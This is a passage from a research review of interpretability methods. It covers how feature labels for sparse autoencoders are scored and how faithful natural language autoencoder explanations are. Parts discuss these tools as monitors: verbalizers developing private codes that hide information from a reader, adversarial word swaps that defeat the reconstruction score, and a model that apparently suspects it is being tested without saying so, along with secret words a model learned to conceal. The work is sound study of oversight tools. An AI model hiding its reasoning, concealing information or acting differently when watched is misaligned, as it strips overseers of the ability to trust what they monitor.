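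The next step is to test the label on other text. Bills and colleagues used simulation, in which a language model reads the label and predicts how active the neuron will be at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Simulating 100,000 latents token by token with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $219,000 by Paulo and colleagues' estimate, so they proposed simpler tests:

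- In detection, the judge model reads the label and decides whether the latent is active anywhere in a text.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones on which the latent is active.

Detection would cost about $5,500 for the same latents and judge. Fuzzing and detection can disagree. Suppose a latent responds to "return" only in texts about investments, but its label is "the word 'return'". The judge can often succeed at fuzzing just by checking which word is marked, but in detection it will wrongly accept texts about returning library books. Fuzzing scores correlated with people's ratings of the labels at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

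### A high score for a label that is too broad

Paulo and colleagues estimate that a typical latent is active in fewer than 0.01 percent of contexts, but they tested each label on 100 texts where the latent was active and 100 where it wasn't. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a latent responds to Wimbledon finals and has the label "tennis". In a million texts, the counts might be:

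| | Latent active | Latent inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Text fits "tennis" | 95 | 2,000 |
| Text doesn't fit "tennis" | 5 | 997,900 |

The label fits 95 percent of the texts where the latent is active. In a test with 100 active texts and 100 randomly chosen inactive ones, a judge who applied the label perfectly would be right about 95 of the active texts and nearly all the inactive ones, for an accuracy of 97 percent. But the latent is active in only 95 of the 2,095 texts about tennis, or 4.5 percent, so someone who expected it to be active in a given tennis text would nearly always be wrong.

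IoU, the overlap score for neurons in image networks, would reveal the problem, because 95 divided by 2,100 is only 0.045. Choosing harder inactive texts would also reveal it. If all 100 were about tennis but not Wimbledon finals, the judge would get every one wrong and its accuracy would fall to 47.5 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of inactive texts needs improvement.

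A label can also score well by being long. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that a latent with five unrelated meanings can score as high as a latent with one if its label lists all five, so a high score isn't evidence that the latent has a single meaning. Paulo and colleagues think shorter labels are generally more useful, but their scores don't take length into account.

### Different latents with the same label

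An accurate label may still not distinguish its latent from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined labels that researchers had written by hand for 722 latents in two small language models. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82 percent of them shared a label with at least one other latent. The label "Plural nouns" appeared 101 times.

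McCann measures how much a label reveals about which latent it belongs to as

log₂ N − the sum of (n_a/N) log₂ n_a over all labels a

where N is the number of latents and n_a is the number with label a. For example, if eight latents share four labels in pairs, identifying a latent takes 3 bits and its label supplies 2, which leaves two candidates. For the 722 latents, identification takes 9.5 bits and the label supplies 6.65. The remaining uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among about seven latents.

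This probably overstates the problem for an ordinary dictionary. The labels come from several layers of two models, so a reader who knew the model and layer would have fewer candidates. The most common labels are also nearly all about whether nouns and verbs are singular or plural, a much narrower range of topics than a dictionary covers. (McCann's totals for the two models, 470 and 277, don't add up to 722, even allowing for the one duplicate the paper mentions.) But the researchers' notes show that some latents with the same label differed in ways the label left out. Among the latents for plural nouns, one note mentions algebra and another mentions scientific contexts.

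Detection can't reveal this, because the label "plural nouns" could accurately predict when each of the 101 latents activates. McCann therefore proposes comparing each latent with others that are active on similar texts. A judge sees the latent's label and two texts, one that activates only that latent and one that activates only its neighbour, and has to pick the text that activates the labelled latent. If the label fits both latents equally well, the judge will be right about half the time. McCann has not yet tried this on real labels.

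### What happens when a latent is turned up

Labels written from excerpts can completely miss a feature's effect on the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition. When they strengthened it, the model produced words related to war. Both observations would make sense if the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but a label based on the inputs would mention only business.

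They tried two ways to write labels from outputs. One applies the logit lens to the feature's direction v:

w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and the matrix W_U turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The other method raises the feature to a high value while the model processes 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, a language model writes a label from the resulting list of tokens.

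One test checked a label against inputs. A language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the average activation was higher for the first five. Another test checked the label against outputs. One set of texts was generated with the feature strengthened, and two more with other features strengthened. A judge then had to pick the set that matched the label, and would be right a third of the time by guessing.

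Labels written from excerpts usually did better on the input test, and labels written from outputs usually did better on the output test, sometimes by 15 to 30 percent. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. The main exception was a more elaborate labelling method for Llama neurons, which did best on the input test. It generates several labels from excerpts and keeps the one with the best simulation score.

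The input test is lenient. If a latent for Wimbledon finals were labelled "tennis", the label would pass if just one of the five tennis sentences mentioned a final, because the latent would be inactive on the other texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that their pass mark may oversimplify, and they describe the output test as noisy. Still, neither weakness obviously favours the combined labels, so the comparison is good evidence that excerpts alone are not enough.

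They also compared the two kinds of label for 100 latents whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar in 41 percent of cases. In 23 percent the output label was more general, and in another 23 percent the two described different aspects that made sense together. In the remaining 13 percent the labels had no clear relation. So a reader who has only one label may miss something important, even when both are reasonably accurate.

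Paulo and colleagues found something similar when they scored each label by how well it described the text a model produced after an intervention. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test. For example, strengthening one latent made the model produce words associated with reputation, although the inputs that activated it had no simple description. A low score for an input label may therefore mean only that the latent is easier to describe by its effect on the output than by the inputs that activate it.

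Output labels can also help show that some latents that seem dead do activate when given the right text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents that had no recorded activations on Neuronpedia, a public database of latents and their labels, and wrote prompts based on the tokens each one promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62 percent of the latents in dictionaries for the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, but only 9 percent of those for MLP layers.

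### Good labels for an untrained network

Heap and colleagues found that SAEs could reconstruct the activations of networks with random weights. They also used fuzzing to score labels for 100 latents from each SAE. In the larger models, the scores for random networks were often close to those for trained networks. The gap was clearer in smaller models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that labels scored much better for a trained one-layer model than for a random one.

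As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the judge wasn't simply accepting any label.

The labels could be correct despite these results. Latents from random networks mostly respond to specific tokens, so "the word 'shovel'" could correctly label one of them even though the network has learned nothing about shovels. A high fuzzing score is therefore evidence that the label fits the latent, but not that the latent represents something the network learned.

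Interventions might distinguish latents from trained networks from those from random networks. Paulo and colleagues found that intervention scores for a trained SAE differed clearly from those for an SAE with random weights. But both SAEs read activations from a trained language model, so the experiment doesn't answer Heap and colleagues' question about random language models. A more direct comparison would apply Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test to latents with similar fuzzing scores from trained and random networks.

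### Spotting the odd one out

A low score can mean that the latent has no clear meaning or that the labeller described it badly. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried to separate these possibilities without using labels. They showed a person five excerpts, four that activated a latent and one that did not, and asked which was the intruder. The four activating excerpts came from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, so strong and weak examples were not mixed.

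People found the intruder 65 percent of the time across 56 latents from a small language model, and 78 percent of the time with the strongest activations. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The researchers took the test themselves, so other people might do worse, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents similarly (a correlation of 0.85).

Paulo and Belrose use this to question the assumption that any interpretable latent can be described briefly in words. Someone might recognise the pattern without being able to describe it, much as the grandmasters may have learned AlphaZero's concepts from examples. But the test doesn't show that such latents exist, because the participants might have been able to explain their choices if asked. Stronger evidence would be a group of latents for which people reliably find the intruder but nobody can write a label that scores well.

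The test also shares a weakness with detection. The intruder comes from texts that activate other latents, so it will usually be about an unrelated topic. If the latent activates on reports of Wimbledon finals and the intruder is a recipe, anyone can pick it out by noticing that the other four texts are about tennis. Using a report of another tennis tournament as the intruder would show whether people had understood the latent more precisely.

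A much stricter test is to replace the latents' real strengths with a person's or a language model's predictions and see whether the original model still works. Paulo and Belrose tried this in earlier work, with mostly negative results. False positives alone could make the replacement fail. If the predictions for each latent wrongly marked it active on 0.2 percent of tokens, a dictionary of 131,000 latents would have about 260 false activations per token, while Paulo and colleagues' dictionaries had fewer than 60 real ones.

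### Labels with several meanings

Newer labelling methods are meant to fix some of these errors. *SAGE* (2025) uses an agent that proposes several labels for a latent, tests them on the SAE and revises them. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) allows a feature to have more than one label. PRISM takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 percent of activations, sorts them into five clusters of similar texts and has a language model label each cluster. For one neuron in GPT-2 XL, the labels included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

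To score a label, the researchers generate texts that fit it and measure how often the neuron or latent is more active on one of those texts than on a control text. Chance is 0.5. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of PRISM's five labels scored 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the older single label. However, the five labels averaged only 0.65, so most of the gain came from choosing the best one. For SAE latents, even the best of the five did no better than a competing method. Both scored 0.57 on GPT-2 Small, and on Gemma 2 PRISM's best label scored 0.54, compared with 0.58 for the competing method.

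This pattern would make sense if SAEs had already separated many of the meanings that share a neuron. But both methods scored low, which suggests that the labels for latents had other problems too. PRISM always makes five clusters, so a latent with one meaning gets five similar labels. The researchers detect this by measuring how alike the labels are.

### Reading a label from a direction

Another approach skips the excerpts when writing a label. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to describe a latent from its decoder direction alone. They add the direction v to the model's activation h for several tokens of a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation:

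h → h + α n v/‖v‖

Here n is the average length of the activations at those tokens, and α, usually 0.2, sets the strength. The layers after this point learn to produce the latent's existing Neuronpedia label. Once trained, the model can label new latents without searching through a large collection of texts.

The best version, based on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, produced output that agreed with the Neuronpedia label for 52 to 81 percent of the latents it had not trained on, depending on the test set. Without training, the same model's output agreed less than 3 percent of the time. The 81 percent figure is for latents near the start of a Matryoshka dictionary, which tend to be more general. The tests used only latents whose labels had passed a quality check, so agreement across a whole dictionary could be lower.

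Labels can also agree and still be wrong. Meng and colleagues trained their verbalizer on labels that other models had written from excerpts, so it may reproduce those labels' mistakes. In a few selected cases, its labels were better than its source's. Neuronpedia's label for one latent mentions lasting, enduring and eternal states, but the verbalizer's label was "forever", the word on which the latent is consistently most active.

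The verbalizer can also describe two directions at once. Given the sum of the directions for enthusiasm and coffee, it produced "love of coffee", and for rivers and overflowing it produced "river overflow". Both phrases include a relation that a list of the two labels would lack. The relation probably comes from the verbalizer producing the most natural phrase, because a sum of directions doesn't preserve relations.

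Lin and Chanin sometimes got reasonable labels from an NLA's verbalizer without training it further. They describe the experiment as very unscientific and don't know why it sometimes works. They also tried scoring each label by using the reconstructor to turn it into a vector and comparing that vector with the latent's direction, but the score was almost always very poor. One possible reason is that the reconstructor learned to produce whole activations, while a latent's direction is only one part of an activation.

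### Correcting a vocabulary or enlarging it

Better labels can't add distinctions that the dictionary lacks, because rewriting a label doesn't change when or how strongly its latent is active. If a dictionary gives the same latents the same strengths for a yellow shovel with a broken handle and a broken shovel with a yellow handle, improving every label will still leave them with the same description.

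Corrected labels can restore distinctions that the old labels lost. Suppose two latents are both labelled "plural nouns", and a researcher renames one of them "plural nouns in algebra". The dictionary already separated the two latents, but readers could not tell them apart by their old labels. A free-text description that mentioned algebra would add information to the old labels but not to the corrected ones. When free text does better than a list of labels, researchers should therefore relabel the latents using both inputs and outputs, check the new labels on difficult cases, and repeat the comparison.

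Besides correcting mistakes, output labels can add information to input labels that are already accurate. "Active on business competition" can be an accurate label, but a reader couldn't work out from it that the latent promotes words about war. Adding that effect gives the reader a fact about the network that no combination of input labels contains, although it takes only ordinary English and no new latents.

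Making a label longer is less likely to enlarge the vocabulary, because a label that lists five topics is equivalent to five shorter labels joined by OR. If the label instead names what the topics have in common, like "vertical rails", it can also be used to predict whether the feature responds to a sixth. Researchers could test whether a label generalizes by hiding one of PRISM's five clusters, writing a label from the other four and checking whether it predicts activity on the hidden one.

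## Whether free text reports what the network represents

A researcher can correct a wrong label by returning to the texts that activate the latent it describes. A sentence from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) has no corresponding latent to return to. For the tennis headline, the verbalizer might write that Djokovic beat Nadal, which a list of labels could not express. But if the activation represents only the two names and a decisive victory, the verbalizer has guessed the winner, and its sentence says more than the labels only by adding something the network may not represent.

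### True themes and false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often explanations make false claims about the input. They applied the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 to ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then split each explanation into claims and checked them against the text. The researchers did not test claims about Opus's processing, which nobody can check by reading the input.

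Claims about the general theme of a text were true more often than claims about specific details. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records falsely stated that the passage mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a particular set of royal annals. Most false claims, like this one, were at least somewhat related to the passage. For the couplet about the rabbit, explanations referred to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that was not in the prompt.

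When the researchers applied the NLA to the last ten tokens of each text, claims that recurred across tokens were more likely to be true. However, the ten explanations are not independent evidence, because the same verbalizer generates them all from activations that share much of their context.

They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, although the results were too noisy to judge individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even though one would expect training to remove them if they contribute less to the reconstruction.

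Some false claims in the explanations may improve the reconstructions. When a language model rewrote the explanations to remove contradictions, the reconstructions became substantially worse. Two contradictory claims can't both be true, so the reconstructor was probably using some false wording, though the rewriting may also have removed true claims.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry most that the verbalizer might infer more than the activation contains. It is a full language model, so if an activation represents only "Korean court records", the verbalizer could add a king's name from general knowledge. SAEs and linear probes perform much simpler calculations, so they are less able to add information. Checking the description against the input text can't fully rule this out, because the added name could be correct even if the activation doesn't represent it.

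### Identifying an activation and describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify the activation. They imagine an explanation that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and represents the model's decision to soften bad news. If those two words are enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation, someone could delete the claim about softening bad news, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without changing the score. In practice, the replacement would probably change the reconstruction slightly, but the score would depend on how close the reconstruction was to the original activation, not on whether the claim was true.

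An arbitrary code shows how far apart reconstruction and truth can be. Suppose the verbalizer describes every tennis report as "a soup recipe", every soup recipe as "a contract" and every contract as "a tennis report", and keeps all the other details accurate. If the reconstructor learns the same code, nothing is lost. In general, let π be any rule that swaps texts one for one. A verbalizer that applies π and a reconstructor that first undoes it give

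AR(π⁻¹(π(z))) = AR(z)

so the loss is exactly the same as before. The loss alone therefore cannot favour true descriptions over systematically false ones. The preference for ordinary English has to come from the supervised start and from the penalty for drifting away from it.

A description can also identify an activation by quoting the input. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor to rebuild activations of the language model Qwen3-8B from only the last 12 tokens of the input, and it explained 64 percent of the variance. An NLA whose verbalizer received activations from 12 consecutive positions reached about 80 percent, but its explanations copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the input, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. A reader learns little from such quotations about what the network did with the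 words.

Defenders of NLAs can cite the editing experiments, in which changing "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation changed the model's answers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edit changed the activation in a relevant way, but note that the evidence came from the model's behaviour, not the reconstruction score. They suggest that researchers routinely edit claims about what a state does and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

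Their argument is correct about what the score can establish, but it doesn't show how often real explanations are false or how much the reconstructor depends on the false parts.

### Changing one claim at a time

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Kevin Denamganaï tested whether the reconstructor of a released NLA could distinguish true descriptions from false ones. The reconstructor turned each description into a vector, and the description whose vector had the higher cosine similarity to the real activation won. Over 40 conversations, the NLA's explanation of an activation won against eight explanations from other conversations 320 out of 320 times. Chalnev's test, in which explanations usually identified the right activation among 1,000, measured the same ability.

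Denamganaï then had a language model change a single claim in each explanation, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". Averaged over conversations, the original beat the altered version only 60.2 percent of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points. That is about one and a half standard errors above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Rewording an explanation without changing its meaning made little difference, which suggests that a private code did not cause the weak result. A simpler reason is that two descriptions that differ by one word are nearly the same text, and the reconstructor turns them into nearly the same vector.

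The experiment assumes that the original explanations are true, which is doubtful. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the input did not support 93 percent of the claims in explanations from a released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B, which is from the model family Denamganaï used. If "trademark" was already wrong, replacing it with "copyright" should not lower the score. The 60 percent may therefore partly reflect false claims in the originals, in which case the reconstructor separates true claims from false ones better than the result suggests.

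Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B by changing each to a false alternative. He measured the quality of a reconstruction as

r = (cosine with the right activation − floor) / (1 − floor)

where the floor is the average cosine with a mismatched activation. A score of 0 is therefore chance and 1 is perfect. The explanations averaged 0.84, but changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only 2.1 percent of cases. With a threshold of 0.02, the figure was 4.2 percent.

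These figures are too low, because the test often misses information that is present. In a control experiment, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. If it missed specific claims equally often, the true share at the 0.05 threshold would be about 7.5 percent, which is still small. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but largely failed when Dingeto hid the content words, so most of the score seems to have come from the general subject of the text.

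Many of the details may have been hard to find in the activation itself. Linear probes recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general subject, after correcting for chance. But the model's next-word predictions still reflected these details, so the network had not simply lost them.

The score is also unreliable for detecting lies. Dingeto simulated an adversary that replaced a true word in an explanation with a false one, choosing the replacement that kept the score as high as possible. This removed about 87 percent of the score's penalty for the lie.

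### Scenes with known content

Claims about real text are hard to judge because nobody knows exactly what an activation contains. Dingeto therefore trained small models on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, which he made by filling the blanks in fixed templates. He knew the correct word for every blank and which blanks the model had reached when he recorded the activation.

The toy NLAs confidently filled in every blank and scored between 0.71 and 0.86. When a probe could read a blank perfectly from the activation, the explanation was correct 44 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the training run. When probes could only partly read a blank, it was correct 15 to 26 percent of the time. For blanks the model had not yet reached, the explanations did no better than chance.

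In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor also developed a private code, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. In one marketplace code, this wording filled a blank that the model had not yet reached, so it couldn't have described the blank's content and must have given the reconstructor some other information.

Dingeto confirmed this with a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. For the blanks that carried a code, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. The reconstruction still depended on true claims. Researchers could use the same check on larger NLAs.

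These results show that ordinary NLA training can produce a fluent code, but not that it has done so in large models. Paraphrasing had little effect on the NLAs for Claude or on the one Denamganaï tested, which is evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. This result is weaker evidence against a code like the one for soup recipes, because a good paraphrase of "a soup recipe" would keep the false meaning.

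Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the language model instead of the NLA. During training, simple linear predictors have to recover chosen content from the activation, and the model minimises

L = L_LM + w L_heads

where L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss, L_heads is the predictors' loss, and w sets how much the predictors matter. In the artificial scenes, new verbalizers then stated the chosen content almost perfectly and the codes disappeared.

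The improvement was smaller in Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text, where 44 percent of the context words that the verbalizer stated were correct, compared with 6 percent without RECAP. A probe was more reliable, scoring a true claim higher than a false one about 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without RECAP. Adding RECAP to a finished model requires more training, and the method protects only content that researchers chose in advance. That content is a fixed vocabulary, so RECAP guarantees the accuracy of free text mainly where a list of labels could have expressed the same content.

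### More useful and less accurate

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed flat, but Lek and colleagues found that it rose when they trained NLAs with the same recipe on three open models. A judge model split each explanation into claims and marked any that the source text contradicted or didn't support. An index combining the share of such claims with the number of writing defects rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. The studies used different language models and judges, so it is unclear which result is typical.

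The explanations became more useful at the same time. Another judge saw only an explanation and answered questions about the source. To test for specific information, Lek and colleagues paired similar sources whose answers differed, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Before reinforcement learning, the judge was typically about two to three times as likely to answer correctly with the right explanation as with the one for the paired source. Within a few hundred training steps, it was about three to eleven times as likely.

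A false detail can still carry true information, which may be how both trends are possible. One source gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation offers several invented names, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. Every name is wrong, but a reader can still tell that the text gives someone's real name. A list of labelled features might not include that useful information, but anyone who repeated the invented names would spread an error.

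A claim can also be true of the network even if the source doesn't support it. When Claude planned to end a line with "rabbit", the word had not yet appeared, so a judge who saw only the source could have marked "rabbit" as unsupported. The rates that Lek and colleagues report therefore don't measure how often statements about what networks represent are false. But many of the unsupported claims are invented details about the input, like the names in this example.

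### Rewarding text for what it rules out

Lek and colleagues also found a gap in what the usual reward can measure. An explanation z fits many possible activations, and the reconstructor has to choose one vector for all of them. If every vector has length 1, the lowest average error it can achieve is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that fit z. An explanation that rules out some possibilities without changing μ(z) therefore earns no extra reward.

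Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The explanation "horizontal" rules out the last two. But the average activation is zero with or without it, so the lowest possible error is 2 in both cases.

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit an explanation. It adds random noise to the activation, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise with the help of the explanation. The noisy vector is

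x = ah + bε, with a² + b² = 1

where h is the activation and ε is the noise. Take h = (1, 0) and a = b = 0.71, and suppose the noise produces x = (0.71, 0.71). This is equally close to "right" and "up". Without the explanation, the best estimate of h is (0.38, 0.38), which has a squared error of 0.53. If the explanation says "horizontal", the best estimate is (0.76, 0), and the error falls to 0.06. The explanation now earns a reward for ruling out "up".

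The full reward sums the errors across many noise levels, from almost pure noise to almost none. Lek and colleagues compared the finished NLAs by how well a judge could use their explanations to classify the source and to predict whether the model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Training | Classification | Predicting behaviour | Unsupported claims |
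|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Standard | 79.7 | 74.9 | 83.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 72.9 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Standard | 84.2 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 84.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus 8B | Standard | 77.5 | 73.6 | 81.3 |
| Apertus 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 69.6 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims by 9 to 17 points without losing much useful information, although the behaviour of two models became harder to predict. This is an improvement, but most claims still had no support in the source. The new reward does not directly favour true claims. If the verbalizer encoded activations as soup recipes and the reconstructor could decode them, the recipes would earn as high a reward as accurate descriptions. It is therefore unclear why Flow-NLA produces fewer false claims, and Lek and colleagues warn that other differences between the training setups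 may have contributed.

### Rewarding true claims directly

Bazzani and Mossing tried a more direct remedy, using a judge model to reward the verbalizer for true claims about the text and penalise it for false ones. Doing this throughout training made the explanations vague. One source text described a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. A standard NLA wrongly connected the event with Berkeley and with Loyola in Chicago, while the supervised one described an academic event in a "likely university setting". The vaguer description is less likely to be false, but it gives little more information than a few broad labels would.

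The researchers therefore added the reward for only the last 50 training steps, after 500 steps without it. This made the explanations substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer, but the verbalizer became worse at reporting concepts they had injected into the activations. The reward also depends on whether claims match the text, not the activation, so the verbalizer can increase its reward by getting better at guessing what the text says.

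Bazzani and Mossing also measured how performance changed during training, using four versions of the NLA with three runs each. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps, but some then fell while the reconstructions kept improving. The scores that fell included those measuring whether explanations named a plausible method for a maths problem that Qwen3-8B had answered without writing down any working, and whether they revealed when a passage from a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information useful to an auditor may contribute little to the reconstruction, so the verbalizer gradually replaces it with information that contributes more.

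Other abilities kept improving for most of training, including naming a secret word that a model had learned to conceal, so less training is not always better. Reconstruction is a poor guide to when training should stop, and researchers have to test the particular ability they need.

### Claims about what a model believes

Claims about a model's beliefs and motives interest auditors most and are the hardest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They applied the NLA to 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to a test. This flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model had never mentioned a test. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4 percent, from two conversations about designing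 evaluations.

As expected, making the prompts more realistic also tended to lower the rate, while steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised it and steering away from that representation lowered it.

Šekrst and Geld reply that these results show only that something in the activations differs between tests and ordinary use. It might be a belief about being tested, or it might represent artificial wording or the format of a benchmark. The steering experiment answers part of this objection, because the researchers derived the steering vector from two similar prompts, only one of which said the model was being tested. But the vector might represent the topic of testing without representing a belief, a distinction Chalmers draws between concepts and attitudes.

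Bazzani and Mossing tested explanations on a question with a clearer right answer. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. They then removed the misleading mark and asked again to find out whether it had caused the model's mistake. A judge tried to work this out from an NLA's explanation of the activation at the mark. The judge's performance stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the changes to the NLA helped much. The activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark. If so, any reason the explanation gives for the mistake is inferred rather than read from the activation.

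Šekrst and Geld would therefore report claims that identify an activation separately from claims about what it does, and treat the latter as hypotheses until an intervention supports them. They would also report the rate of false claims about the input as a minimum estimate of the rate of false claims about processing. The warning is sensible, but claims about processing could also be false less often than claims about the input.

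### What explanations leave out

An explanation can be entirely true and still leave out something the network represents. The missing content may still be possible to put into words. Training may not reward the verbalizer for mentioning it, or the verbalizer may not have learned to recognise it. The content may also be clearer elsewhere in the network. For six secret words, Bazzani and Mossing's ordinary NLA named the word more often when they gave it an activation from a layer earlier than the one they had trained it on.

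Information in a model's activations can be put into words even when the model fails to use it to answer a question. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the questions, the model was more accurate when it read an NLA's explanations of its own activations than when it read the original text. The activations evidently contained information that the model did not use well when asked directly but that the NLA could express in ordinary English.

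Dingeto found the opposite problem, in which a probe could read content that the verbalizer omitted or got wrong. In the marketplace scenes, probes read some blanks correctly 55 to 72 percent of the time, but explanations stated them correctly only 15 to 26 percent of the time. With RECAP on Pythia-160M, when a probe and the verbalizer found equally many of the words, about 80 percent of the probe's answers were correct, compared with 44 to 63 percent of the verbalizer's. Larger reconstructors and a direct reward for truth did not close the gap. The missing content was ordinary words that are easy to state in a sentence, so the failure came from the verbalizer rather than from a limit of English.

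Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a verbalizer might read information that the network stores nonlinearly, which a linear probe or an SAE would miss. So if a probe can't find something a verbalizer describes, the verbalizer hasn't necessarily invented it.

To show that some content can't be put into words, researchers would need to rule out these ordinary failures. They could choose a hidden trigger, use interventions to confirm that the model responds to it, and train a verbalizer on correct descriptions of many similar triggers. If the verbalizer learned to describe other properties of the same activations but never a trigger left out of its training, the hidden trigger would be a good candidate for content that this kind of model can't verbalize. If a person could describe the trigger after studying the interventions, the limit would be the verbalizer's access to its activations,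 not what English can express.
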